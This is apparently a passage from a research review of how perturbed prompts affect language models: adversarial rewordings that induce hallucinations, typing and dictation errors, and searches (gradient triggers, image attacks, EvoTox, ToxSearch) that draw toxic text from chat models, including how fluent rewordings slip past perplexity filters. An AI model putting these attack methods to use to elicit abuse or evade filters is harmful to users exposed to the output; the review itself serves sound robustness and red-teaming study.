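The classifier behind these categories could assign several faults to the same answer. Even so, the five shares for SECA add up to only 81%, so the classifier found no fault in at least 19% of the supposed failures. The human check of the judge also suggests that some of these failures were not real. One annotator agreed with 75% of the judge's hallucination labels, and the other agreed with 87%. They also accepted 82% and 89% of the rewordings that the judge passed as equivalent.

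If these two kinds of error are independent, between 61% and 78% of the recorded successes are genuine. The attack success rate for GPT-5 mini would then fall from 70% to between 43% and 55% on FaithEval, and from 25% to between 15% and 19% on the financial filings. This adjustment is rough, and the adjusted rates may still be too high. The black-box searches used the judge's grades to choose which wordings to keep, so they could succeed by finding answers that the judge misgrades. Even so, a failure rate of 15% would be a serious problem for a system that had answered 94% of the original questions faithfully.

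### Making a question harder to read

In *The Illusionist's Prompt*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the same six guidelines for rewriting every question, rather than searching for the worst wording of each one. The guidelines fall into three pairs. The first pair makes the text harder to read by adding clauses and rearranging phrases. The second makes it less formal by using rhetorical questions and rare grammatical patterns. The third makes it less concrete by replacing plain terms with synonyms, metaphors, emojis or spellings that use digits for letters.

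Wang and colleagues applied the guidelines to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 10, with higher scores for more factual errors. GPT-4o mini's average score rose from 2.94 to 4.78, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 2.45 to 4.13. LLaMA2-7B-chat had the largest increase, from 3.89 to 6.09. The paper describes Gemini's rise as an increase of 69%, which is the change in its average score and not in the number of wrong answers.

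Giving the models Google search results did not solve the problem. With search results, GPT-4o mini scored 2.92 on the original questions and 4.80 on the rewritten ones, almost the same as without them.

It is doubtful that these rewrites kept the meaning. Wang and colleagues measured similarity with a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The rewritten questions scored 0.66 on average, on a scale where identical text scores 1 and unrelated questions score about 0.07. Such a score can't establish that two questions have the same answer, as the equations 24 = 2p and 24 = 3p showed. Metaphors and emojis can also be read in more than one way, and the researchers did not separately test whether the questions were equivalent.

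In a preliminary test, human raters judged GPT-4o's answers to questions rewritten with one pair of guidelines at a time. Accuracy fell from 92% to 83% with less formal wording, 75% with less readable wording and 67% with less concrete wording. All four figures are multiples of 1/12, so the sample may have been as small as 12 questions. The guidelines for less concrete wording, which caused the biggest drop, allow emojis and altered spelling and are the least likely to preserve the meaning. These results therefore show that obscure questions get worse answers, which is less surprising than SECA's finding that clear questions can also get worse answers.

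### Fluent text compared with gibberish

Liang and colleagues compared SECA with a gradient-guided search that produces gibberish prompts, using subsets of 218 questions and 30 tries per question. Llama 3 3B hallucinated on 48% of the unaltered questions, 80% of SECA's rewordings and 6% of the gibberish prompts. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 10%, 37% and 0.6%.

The gibberish search did worse than making no change, which suggests that it was a weak version of the method. It began by adding a meaningless ending to the question. According to Liang and colleagues, this lowered the probability of the wrong letter so much that the later steps never made up the loss. The search considered 32 changes at each step, compared with 1,024 in the search that Yao and colleagues used. A search that could fall back on the original question would have matched the 48%. The comparison shows that SECA works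 better than this search, but not how much better fluent text is in general.

Sharma and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying five methods to the same task and requiring each altered question to keep its meaning. They used five small open models and three test sets. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the attack success rates were:

| Method | Change to the question | Average success |
|---|---|---|
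| AutoDAN | Replaces words with synonyms | 2% |
| GCG | Replaces tokens, guided by gradients | 11% |
| PAIR | Rewrites the question, guided by a judge's feedback | 21% |
| SECA | Rewrites the question, guided by output probabilities | 34% |
| SRA | Adds up to three tokens at the end | 47% |

Swapping individual tokens can easily make a model answer wrongly, but it usually changes the question's meaning too, so rewriting the whole question worked better. In a small experiment with Gemma 3 1B, an open Google model, Sharma and colleagues varied how far the token swaps could take the question from the original. With loose limits, the gradient-guided search made the model fail on every question, but the judge rejected 86% to 100% of these successes because the question no longer meant the same thing. With the strictest limit, the search succeeded on 80% of the questions before the meaning check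 and 20% after it.

The most successful method in the table added a few stray tokens to the question without rewording it. In one example, it added the letter "A" to a question about the suspected cause of an earthquake. Llama 3.2 1B responded as if the question were multiple choice, made up a list of options and chose a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues count these additions as meaning-preserving because they contain no new information, but warn that the method is not strictly comparable with the others. The method also looked for any answer that a judge would call a hallucination, whereas AutoDAN, GCG and SECA all tried to make the model say "Unable to answer".

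Fluent rewordings do help an attacker avoid detection. Wang and colleagues tested a filter that blocks unusual text, as measured by high perplexity. It blocked every gibberish prompt from Yao and colleagues' method but none of Wang and colleagues' rewritten questions.

### Reasoning models and the frontier

The best evidence about a stronger model comes from Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*. They trained a small model to write rewordings that cause wrong answers, rather than running a new search for every question. In the first stage of training, the model was rewarded for rewordings that differed from one another and that kept the meaning, according to a judge model. In the second, it was rewarded only when the rewording also made Qwen 2.5 3B give a wrong answer to a question it had previously got right. Rewordings that changed the meaning earned no reward in either stage.

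Yu and colleagues then tried the rewordings on eight models, again using only questions each model had first answered correctly. The table gives the range of error rates across three sets of factual questions for four of the models.

| Model | Wrong after one rewording | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38% to 48% | 82% to 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 35% to 48% | 71% to 87% |
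| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% to 50% | 50% to 65% |
| GPT-5 | 6% to 10% | 15% to 26% |

GPT-5 did far better than the others. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain this, because DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model and failed about as often as the small models on a single rewording. Broader knowledge may be part of the reason, since a model that hasn't learned a fact well may get one wording right by luck and another wrong. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, GPT-5 answered 69% of the original questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 only 32%.

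The rates for GPT-5 may be too high as a measure of the harm that wording can do, because a model can also change its answer when someone asks the identical question twice. They may also be too low, because the training rewarded rewordings that fooled Qwen 2.5 3B, and a search aimed at GPT-5 itself might find more harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues' results for the smaller GPT-5 models came from searches aimed at those models, although on a different task.

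*REALISTA* (2026), a follow-up to SECA published in May, reports success against large reasoning models that answer in their own words. According to its abstract, earlier attacks with realistic rewordings had failed in that setting. SECA can only choose between complete rewordings that another model has written. REALISTA can also blend them. It starts by collecting valid rewordings and treats the change from the original question to each one as a direction in a model's internal representation of text. It then searches over mixtures of these directions:

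$$z = z_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i d_i$$

Here *z*₀ is the list of numbers that represents the original question, *dᵢ* is the direction towards the *i*-th rewording, and *αᵢ* sets how far to move in that direction. Suppose one rewording makes a question more formal and another reverses the order of its clauses. The search can then combine half of the first change with all of the second. Because the amounts vary continuously, the search can make small adjustments that would be impossible if it had to pick from a list of rewordings. The last step turns the numbers back into text.

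Earlier methods searched this space without such limits and often reached points that no longer corresponded to a valid rewording. Restricting the search to mixtures of valid changes should reduce the problem, but a mixture may still alter the meaning even if each change alone preserves it. The strength of the results therefore depends on the check of the final text, as it did with SECA. If the successes hold up, the failures that SECA found are not merely a result of making the model choose a letter before writing out any reasoning. On open models, *REALISTA* matched or outperformed earlier realistic attacks.

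None of these studies covers the frontier models released in the second half of 2026. The most capable model in Yu and colleagues' tests is GPT-5, from 2025, and its low error rates suggest that newer models would also resist rewordings written for weaker ones. Their response to a search for rewordings aimed directly at them is much less certain. Sharma and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how often the attack succeeded, and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

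## How much do typos, stray words and speech errors reduce accuracy?

The searches for altered tokens and harmful rewordings measured the worst case, but the average case matters more for people who mistype a question or dictate it badly. Such errors usually lower a capable model's accuracy by a few percentage points. The loss is larger when errors affect much of the text, and often when the model has to work out an answer instead of picking one from a list.

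### One stray word

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word to the end of 900 questions, 300 each from ARC-Easy (school science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU. They chose only questions whose answer was one token or, in GSM8K, a whole number. The added word was polite ("kindly"), unrelated to the question ("banana") or insulting, and a toxicity classifier sorted the insults into three grades. Seven models answered the questions, limited to one token per answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

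| Model | Unaltered | Polite word | Random word | Highly toxic word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
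| Average | 35.4 | 33.8 | 29.6 | 30.8 |

Toxicity can't be the main cause of the drop in accuracy, because a random word such as "banana", which is not toxic, reduced accuracy more than the strongest insults did in six of the seven models. The paper's abstract states that "increasing toxicity results in decreasing accuracy", and this holds across the three grades of insult for four of the seven models. But strong insults may also differ from mild ones in other ways, such as how odd they look at the end of a science question.

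Shimgekar and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for the model, question length and the rarity of the answer. They estimated that each one-unit increase in the toxicity score lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Even if a unit is one standard deviation rather than the score's full range, the most abusive word would lower accuracy by only about one percentage point more than a harmless one.

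The position of the word mattered much more. A highly toxic word at the end of the question cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 20.5% of its original value, while one in the middle cut it by 1.8%. The losses also varied by subject. Gemini's came mostly from mathematics, where its score fell from 82% to 53% with a random word. GPT-5 nano stayed at about 95% in mathematics and lost most of its points on MMLU. These patterns differ so much that it is hard to infer one general effect of stray words.

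Most of the accuracy loss seems to depend on limiting answers to one token. When the models could answer freely, the average drop shrank from 5.9 points to 1.5 for random words and from 4.6 points to 1.1 for highly toxic ones. Gemini's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 77.7% with random words and 77.5% with highly toxic ones, and GPT-5 nano's fell from 76.2% to 74.6% and 75.3%. Only 4 of the 35 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Shimgekar and colleagues present the free-answer test as a robustness check, but it is closer to how people use chatbots than the main experiment is. Its results leave little support for the claim that rudeness makes a model less accurate, even though the paper found internal activity that tracked the insults in three small models.

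### Typing errors

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They added heavy typing errors, giving each word a 50% chance of being changed. They also inserted runs of extra spaces, put five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, and had GPT-4o reword the questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for five of the eight models.

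| Model | Unaltered | Typing errors | Extra spaces | Quotation marks | Free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 69.5 | 73.2 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 21.9 | 46.7 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, matches the drop that quotation marks caused in Llama 3.1 8B. Few people type that way, and the same marks lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by less than two points. Rewording had almost no effect on most models, which agrees with the small average changes that Faghih and colleagues found.

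GPT-5's drop of 9.3 points is a poor guide to how it performs in normal use, because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and it scored below Qwen3 32B even on unaltered questions. They also ran each test only once, so some of the answers that changed would have changed even without a change to the question.

Reasoning before answering protected Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. Averaged over three kinds of noise, including typing errors and extra spaces, its accuracy dropped by 2.8 points without written reasoning and 2.4 points with it. Both drops are smaller than those in the table, probably because this analysis pooled all the questions, which gave large test sets more weight, and excluded replies from which a program could not extract an answer.

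People usually mistype far fewer than half their words. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* covers 18 open models from three families and includes a lighter setting with about one error for every ten words. The table shows how much of its original score each family lost at that rate.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% gain | 5.6% | 3.0% |
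| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Accuracy losses were generally larger in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. This was true of Russian in two of the three model families, although the internet has plenty of Russian text. Larger models did better in the Gemma family, where the loss across all languages fell from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest. In the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%.

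The type of task mattered too. Qwen models were almost unaffected by the lighter errors when they had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. In school mathematics, their accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27% at the heaviest setting, with seven errors for every ten words. The kind of error also mattered. At the same setting, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 39% on the mathematics problems with simulated human slips, 16% with real edits from Wikipedia and 12% with errors that ignored the keyboard layout. The Wikipedia edits reduced accuracy more than the simulated slips partly because some replaced whole words.

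In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) gradually increased the number of typing errors in English questions. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained errors. When every word contained an error, accuracy in school mathematics was 30 to 40 points lower. Three errors in each of a few words reduced accuracy more than one error in each of many, presumably because a word with three errors is often unrecognisable.

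*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) studies deliberate noise, rather than typing errors, as a way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. The researchers inserted invisible characters after every visible one, so the question looks normal on screen but reaches the model as single letters separated by noise. On GSM8K, Qwen3 30B scored 95.6% on the original questions, 57.5% with one invisible character after each letter, and 2.2% with three. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a larger reasoning model, scored 94.4%, 88.5% and 70.6%.

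Breaking words into letters caused little of the accuracy loss in large models. When Zhuo and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B the questions one letter at a time with no added characters, its accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. A model that can still solve 70% of problems when three-quarters of the characters are noise is unlikely to lose much accuracy from an occasional typo.

### Speech and dictation

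Besides making mistakes, people who ask a question aloud hesitate, restart sentences and put things in a different order than when they type. Some dictation programs now use a language model to tidy up the result. Hu and colleagues simulated this without recordings by having Qwen 2.5 7B rewrite written questions as a person might say them, then applying several kinds of tidying. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions in mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge.

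The table shows the relative change in accuracy, averaged over the six test sets. The last column includes only questions that a judge model classified as unchanged in meaning.

| Version of the question | All questions | Same meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared speech | −4.1% | −3.7% |
| Conversational speech | −7.4% | −7.0% |
| Conversational speech without "um" and "like" | −7.6% | −6.7% |
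| Speech with the wording tidied by a model | −7.0% to −8.1% | −5.5% to −6.4% |
| Speech compressed by a model | −24.1% | −14.9% |
| Typed, with neighbouring keys hit by mistake | −5.0% | −4.6% |
| Typed, with adjacent letters swapped | −2.8% | −2.3% |
| Typed, with missing spaces | −0.9% | −0.8% |

Hu and colleagues summarise this as an average loss of 9.7% for speech and 3.0% for typing. The speech figure is much higher because it includes compression, which shortened the questions by more than a third and sometimes changed their meaning. Without compression, it is 6.8%, still more than twice the figure for typing.

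Hesitations explain only part of the loss. Adding fillers such as "um" to a written question reduced accuracy by 4.4%, but deleting them from the simulated speech did not improve it. Tidying the wording with a language model didn't help either. A company that adds such a rewriting step to its dictation software may therefore be making answers worse, although a stronger model than the two small ones in this study might do less harm.

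Speech reduced accuracy more than typing did only when the models had to construct an answer. In mathematics and programming, the drop was 6 to 7 points larger for speech, and it was larger for every model on every test set. The two multiple-choice sets showed no measurable difference. A list of options may help a model identify the point of a rambling question, but these sets also covered different subjects, so the format may not fully explain the result.

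Hu and colleagues compared Qwen3 8B with and without a reasoning step on 164 mathematics problems. Replacing letters at random lowered accuracy by 7.3 points without reasoning and had no measurable effect with it. Conversational speech lowered accuracy by 6.4 points without reasoning and 5.5 with it, while compression lowered it by 27.0 points without reasoning and 33.5 with it. This pattern seems plausible, since a reasoning model can work out what a misspelt word means but cannot restore a missing detail. However, these results come from one small model on one test set, and *Brittlebench* found much less benefit from reasoning for Claude Opus 4.5.

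These effects are also small compared with the background variation. When Hu and colleagues scored the same unaltered questions twice, 7.5% of the results changed because of tiny numerical differences in how the computer processed them. Those changes largely cancel out in an average, but they make it impossible to attribute any single wrong answer to an "um".

The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of real audio. Simulated transcripts don't contain the errors of a speech recogniser, which can get the name of a person or drug wrong, or add a phrase that nobody spoke. The study swapped some words for others that sound the same, with almost no effect, but it made at most three swaps per question and didn't change numbers.

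### Easy questions, asked several times

In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including current ones, on 544 text and image questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

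The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same models averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

That gap alone doesn't show that small changes confuse the models, because part of it comes from the number of tries, as with best-of-*K* scoring. A model that was right 97% of the time and made errors at random would get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. Some variants also change the objects in the question instead of only rewording it.

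The failure rates don't describe easy questions in general, either, because an original question entered the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where a misread picture is a more likely cause than the wording. The exam does show that the best models of late 2026 still make occasional mistakes on simple, clean input. Any study of typing errors in these models would first have to measure how often they fail on clean input.

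### Wrong answers and hallucinations

Nearly all the figures above measure accuracy, which counts every reply other than the right answer as equally bad. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 5. With typos added to the questions, it answers 74 correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 14. Its accuracy has fallen by six points, but it has made three fewer false statements.

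Researchers who measure hallucination separately use different formulas. *FactNet* (2026), a large database of facts for testing models, counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not refuse. In the example, that rate falls from 15.8% to 14.0%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) treats a justified refusal as correct and counts a hallucination only when a model answers a question it should have declined. The same replies could therefore score low on one formula and high on another.

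Even when an answer to a factual question is marked wrong, it may not be false. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a program that looks for an exact match will reject a valid answer if it is missing from the list of accepted ones. The one-token limit in *Prompt PerturbAItions* has a similar weakness, because a model that began its reply with an introductory word would have scored zero. Refusals also scored zero, but they were rare, at no more than about 2% for any model and test set.

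Noise in a prompt can lower a model's score without making it say anything false, and programming is the clearest case. *Brittlebench* included HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Word-level noise reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. The models copied the damaged words into their programs, for example by writing a variable name with a space in the middle, so the programs would not run even though their logic was often sound. The same noise reduced scores on school mathematics, where copying a misspelling does no harm, by only 15 points for Qwen3 32B and 3 for Llama 3.3 70B.

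Some direct evidence on hallucination comes from everyday questions, though it does not cover typing errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) cites an analysis of 369,837 real queries that found hallucination was more common when a question left out necessary information or had deeply nested clauses. The wording may not be the cause, because nobody varied the questions experimentally. People may write longer and vaguer questions about difficult subjects.

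### The likely effect on current models

None of the controlled studies of noise covers the frontier models of late 2026. The best available guide is Claude Opus 4.5, which lost about four points on multiple-choice questions when roughly half the words contained typing errors. I expect a current frontier model to lose no more than a point or two, and perhaps nothing measurable, with one mistake in every ten or twenty words of English. A stray word should have a similarly small effect if the model can answer freely, and an ordinary rewording should make almost no difference on average.

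Accuracy may fall further in two cases. In languages such as Bengali and Hindi, small open models often lost around a tenth of their score from light typing errors, and nobody has shown how much of that loss remains in the largest models. Small models also lost about 7% of their accuracy when questions in mathematics and programming were dictated, and reasoning recovered little of it. A frontier model would probably lose less, though this is a guess.

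Even a drop in accuracy of one percentage point is worth measuring. A service that answers 100,000 questions a day would give 1,000 more wrong answers daily, and unless its operator counted refusals and false statements separately, they wouldn't know how many of those answers had misled anyone.

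## Can perturbed input draw toxic text from a model?

Perturbed input can draw toxic text from a model, but most of the evidence comes from models without assistant training or from searches that make the prompt itself more hostile. There is little evidence that ordinary typing errors do so. Toxicity is also harder to measure than hallucination, because it is a matter of judgement, while a false answer can be checked against the right one.

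### How researchers measure toxicity

For most of the past decade, the usual tool for measuring toxicity was the Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit launched as a free service in 2017. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive people out of a discussion. According to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to evaluate their models. It will remain in service until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help in moving to another tool.

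A text with a Perspective score of 0.9 can have far less than a 90% chance of being toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic. Even if 0.9 meant odds of nine to one in that set, the odds would fall to 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%, where only 1 output in 100 is toxic.

Perspective also misjudges some kinds of text more than others. Like other toxicity classifiers, it often flags harmless writing in minority dialects. It also tends to overrate the toxicity of sentences that mention being gay, and it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 but the same insult in English 0.97. It scores only the first 501 characters, so it misses abuse at the end of a long reply. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a well-known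 set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark.

The alternatives to Perspective also have problems. A word list misses politely worded hatred. Llama Guard, Meta's open safety classifier, works from a written policy, so its results depend on who wrote it. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier with both a clear definition of what it measures and a fixed version that researchers can cite. They have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but after December nobody will be able to score new outputs on the same scale.

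Repeated sampling magnifies classifier errors. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. If a test samples 25 outputs per prompt and counts the prompt as a failure when any of them is flagged, about 22% of prompts will fail even if the model never writes anything toxic.

### Toxic endings to ordinary sentences

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the well-known prompt set *RealToxicityPrompts* from about 100,000 English sentences from the web. They cut each sentence in half and had five language models, none with assistant training, continue the first half. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, and the researchers counted a prompt as a failure if Perspective scored the toxicity of any continuation at 0.5 or more.

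The five models failed on 82% to 90% of toxic openings and 44% to 60% of non-toxic ones, where a failure means that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. GPT-3, the largest of the five, failed on half of the non-toxic openings. If every opening carried the same risk, that would correspond to a toxic continuation about 2.7% of the time. Some openings are riskier than others, so the true average must be higher, but the published figure isn't enough to calculate it.

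Two details make the result less surprising. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text in 25 tries 33% of the time with no prompt, compared with 48% after a non-toxic opening, so much of the failure rate reflects what the model had learned from the web rather than anything in the prompt. Gehman and colleagues also deliberately chose many toxic sentences, because random web text contains few. Their counts imply that at least 35% of the "non-toxic" openings were the first half of a sentence that Perspective had scored as toxic overall, and an abusive ending is a fairly accurate prediction for such a sentence.

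The classifier, Perspective, is another source of doubt. Three of the researchers judged 100 of GPT-2's outputs themselves and agreed with Perspective on 80%, compared with 88% for text written by people.

Newer models produce toxic text much less often. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) ran the first 1,000 of these prompts 100 times each on Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. A different classifier labelled 0.6% of OLMo's outputs as toxic. The paper links to the base versions of both models, which have no assistant training, so the figure does not describe a chatbot.

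The rate of toxic output averaged 0.6% but varied widely between prompts. Most prompts never produced any, but an opening that broke off after "band of merry Trump-" did so in 27 of 100 runs on Llama and 3 of 100 on OLMo. The 95% confidence interval for the Llama rate is 19% to 36%, so chance can't explain the gap between the models. Another political opening produced toxic text in 19 of 100 runs on both models. Running each prompt only once would usually have missed the problem.

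Goethals and colleagues then looked for the words in the prompts that were responsible for the toxic output. Their method replaces one word at a time with underscores, runs the altered prompt another 100 times, and records which replacements bring the number of toxic outputs below five. If no single replacement does, it replaces combinations of words. One prompt described a website's call to fly the Confederate flag "with pride", and Llama's continuations were toxic in 9 of 100 runs. Replacing the word "Under" reduced that to zero, and replacing "call" reduced it to one.

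These are real perturbations, compared with an unaltered original, and they show that a trivial change can matter. But they mostly show toxicity going down. The cut-off is also too lenient for prompts that start close to it. OLMo's continuations of the same opening were toxic in 6 of 100 runs. If its true rate was 6%, 100 more runs of the unaltered prompt would meet the cut-off, with fewer than five toxic continuations, about 28% of the time. For several of the hidden words, the count fell to zero or one, which is more convincing. But "Under" has no obvious connection with abuse, so the underscores may have worked by disrupting the sentence.

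The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write new prompts around five words picked at random from these explanations, and the share of OLMo's outputs that were toxic rose from 0.6% to 3.0%. When the words came from anywhere in the worst prompts, the share was 2.3%. With about 100 new prompts in each group, the difference between 2.3% and 3.0% could easily be due to chance.

Even the lower rates matter for a product with many users. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on an earlier Google language model, warned that one toxic suggestion in 100 would be "very problematic for applications".

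### Trigger phrases

Gehman and colleagues used sentences as they found them. A year earlier, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, had searched for short strings that would make GPT-2 write racist text whatever the user typed next. Their objective was

$$\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_{y,\,t}\left[\sum_{i} \log\big(1 - p(y_i \mid a, t, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\big)\right]$$

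Here *a* is the trigger, *t* is a user's text and *y* is a racist statement. The logarithm falls as the probability of each token in the statement rises, so minimising the sum makes the statement more likely. Averaging over many statements and many user texts makes the trigger universal. The search for altered tokens in *LLM Lies* instead targeted a single sentence from a single prompt.

The search starts with a string of repeated filler words and uses gradients to shortlist replacements for each one, keeping the few best versions as it moves from left to right. Wallace and colleagues found they could leave out the user texts and use just 30 racist statements they had written themselves. A trigger found on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters also worked on one three times as large, so an attacker would not need access to the target model's internals.

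The published trigger, however, includes the name of a racial group, so it gave GPT-2 a subject as well as pushing it towards a tone. The paper's most quoted result is that triggers made question-answering models answer 72% of "why" questions with a violent phrase. Those models answer by copying words from a passage, and the trigger had put the phrase in the passage, so the models did not produce the violent words themselves. Inserting the phrase alone worked much less often, so the surrounding tokens did have an effect.

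### Text attacks and altered images

By 2023, developers were training chat models not to produce toxic text. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether that training could withstand a deliberate search for inputs that would defeat it. They took harmless conversations, let an attack add at most 30 tokens to the user's message, and counted the attack as successful if the reply contained a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The table shows the results for ARCA, the stronger of the two attacks they tried.

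| Model | Training | Tokens added before the question | Tokens added after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text prediction only | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA | Chat, with no safety training | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna | Chat and safety training | 6% | 8% |

The last row is weak evidence that safety training works, because these attacks often miss weaknesses that exist. Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems with known solutions. They first used brute force to find short strings that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token. After the word "Barack", for example, the next token is nearly always "Obama", but certain earlier text makes it a closing bracket. They then gave the attacks the same task. ARCA found a solution in 11% of cases and the other attack in 3%, although every case had one. With ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA still solved only 31%.

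Attacks with altered images, by contrast, succeeded every time on all four of the image-accepting chat models that Carlini and colleagues tested. Each attack started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to make the reply begin with a toxic phrase. Pixels vary almost continuously, so a search can improve an image in tiny steps, whereas in text it can only swap one whole token for another. Attacks that adjust a text model's embeddings directly have the same advantage.

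When the researchers asked one model for a vile letter to a neighbour, it wrote a mild complaint. When they added an altered image to the request, it wrote a string of obscenities. The result shows that the models could still produce abusive text after safety training. The images were patterns of noise with no limit on how much the pixels could change, so the result doesn't show that a small flaw in a user's photograph would make a model write abusive text.

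Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed, and they were soon proved right. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) describes a later gradient-guided search that found a single suffix that made several models comply with harmful requests. Cherepanova and Zou's gibberish prompts are closer to the original test, because they forced Vicuna-7B to produce 81% of a set of threats, insults and other harmful sentences. This figure is not directly comparable with the 8% in the table, since the targets were different and the search did not have to work inside an existing conversation. But it does show that weak attacks were a major reason for the low figure.

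### Searching for prompts that look natural

More recent searches look for fluent prompts and need only black-box access. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) describes *EvoTox*, in which a second language model rewrites a question in five ways, each meant to draw out a different kind of abuse, such as racist or sexist text. The model under test answers all five, Perspective scores the answers, and the version whose answer scores highest becomes the starting point for the next round. A ten-round search uses 50 prompts.

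Corbo and colleagues used one language model to rewrite prompts so that they would draw toxic text from another. They tested four chat models, from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and ran the method 100 times for each pairing of models. The rewritten prompts drew responses with higher toxicity scores than random questions, known jailbreak prompts and earlier automated attacks did. The method worked best when the rewriting model had no safety training, and the size of that model made little difference.

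The Perspective scores were modest, levelling off at an average of about 0.35. Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists judged a sample of the replies much more harshly. On a scale from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic), they gave replies to the original questions an average of 1.6 and replies to the evolved questions 4.5. Perspective probably scored the replies too low, since it often misses prejudice expressed in formal language. The raters agreed only moderately, but that doesn't explain so large a gap.

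*ToxSearch* uses a wider range of changes, including synonyms, antonyms, negation, translation into Hindi and back, and typing errors. Shelar and Desell ran it on Llama 3.1 8B and collected the 437 most successful prompts. The replies had toxicity scores between 0.28 and 0.60, with an average of 0.34, so most would not count as toxic under the 0.5 threshold that Gehman and colleagues used. Six other small models given the same prompts had lower average scores, between 0.16 and 0.24.

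They read this drop as a sign that the prompts transfer only partly. Some of the drop probably comes from how the search selected prompts. It scored each prompt once and kept those with the highest scores, so it favoured prompts that had scored high by chance. Running them again on Llama 3.1 8B itself would probably have lowered the average too.

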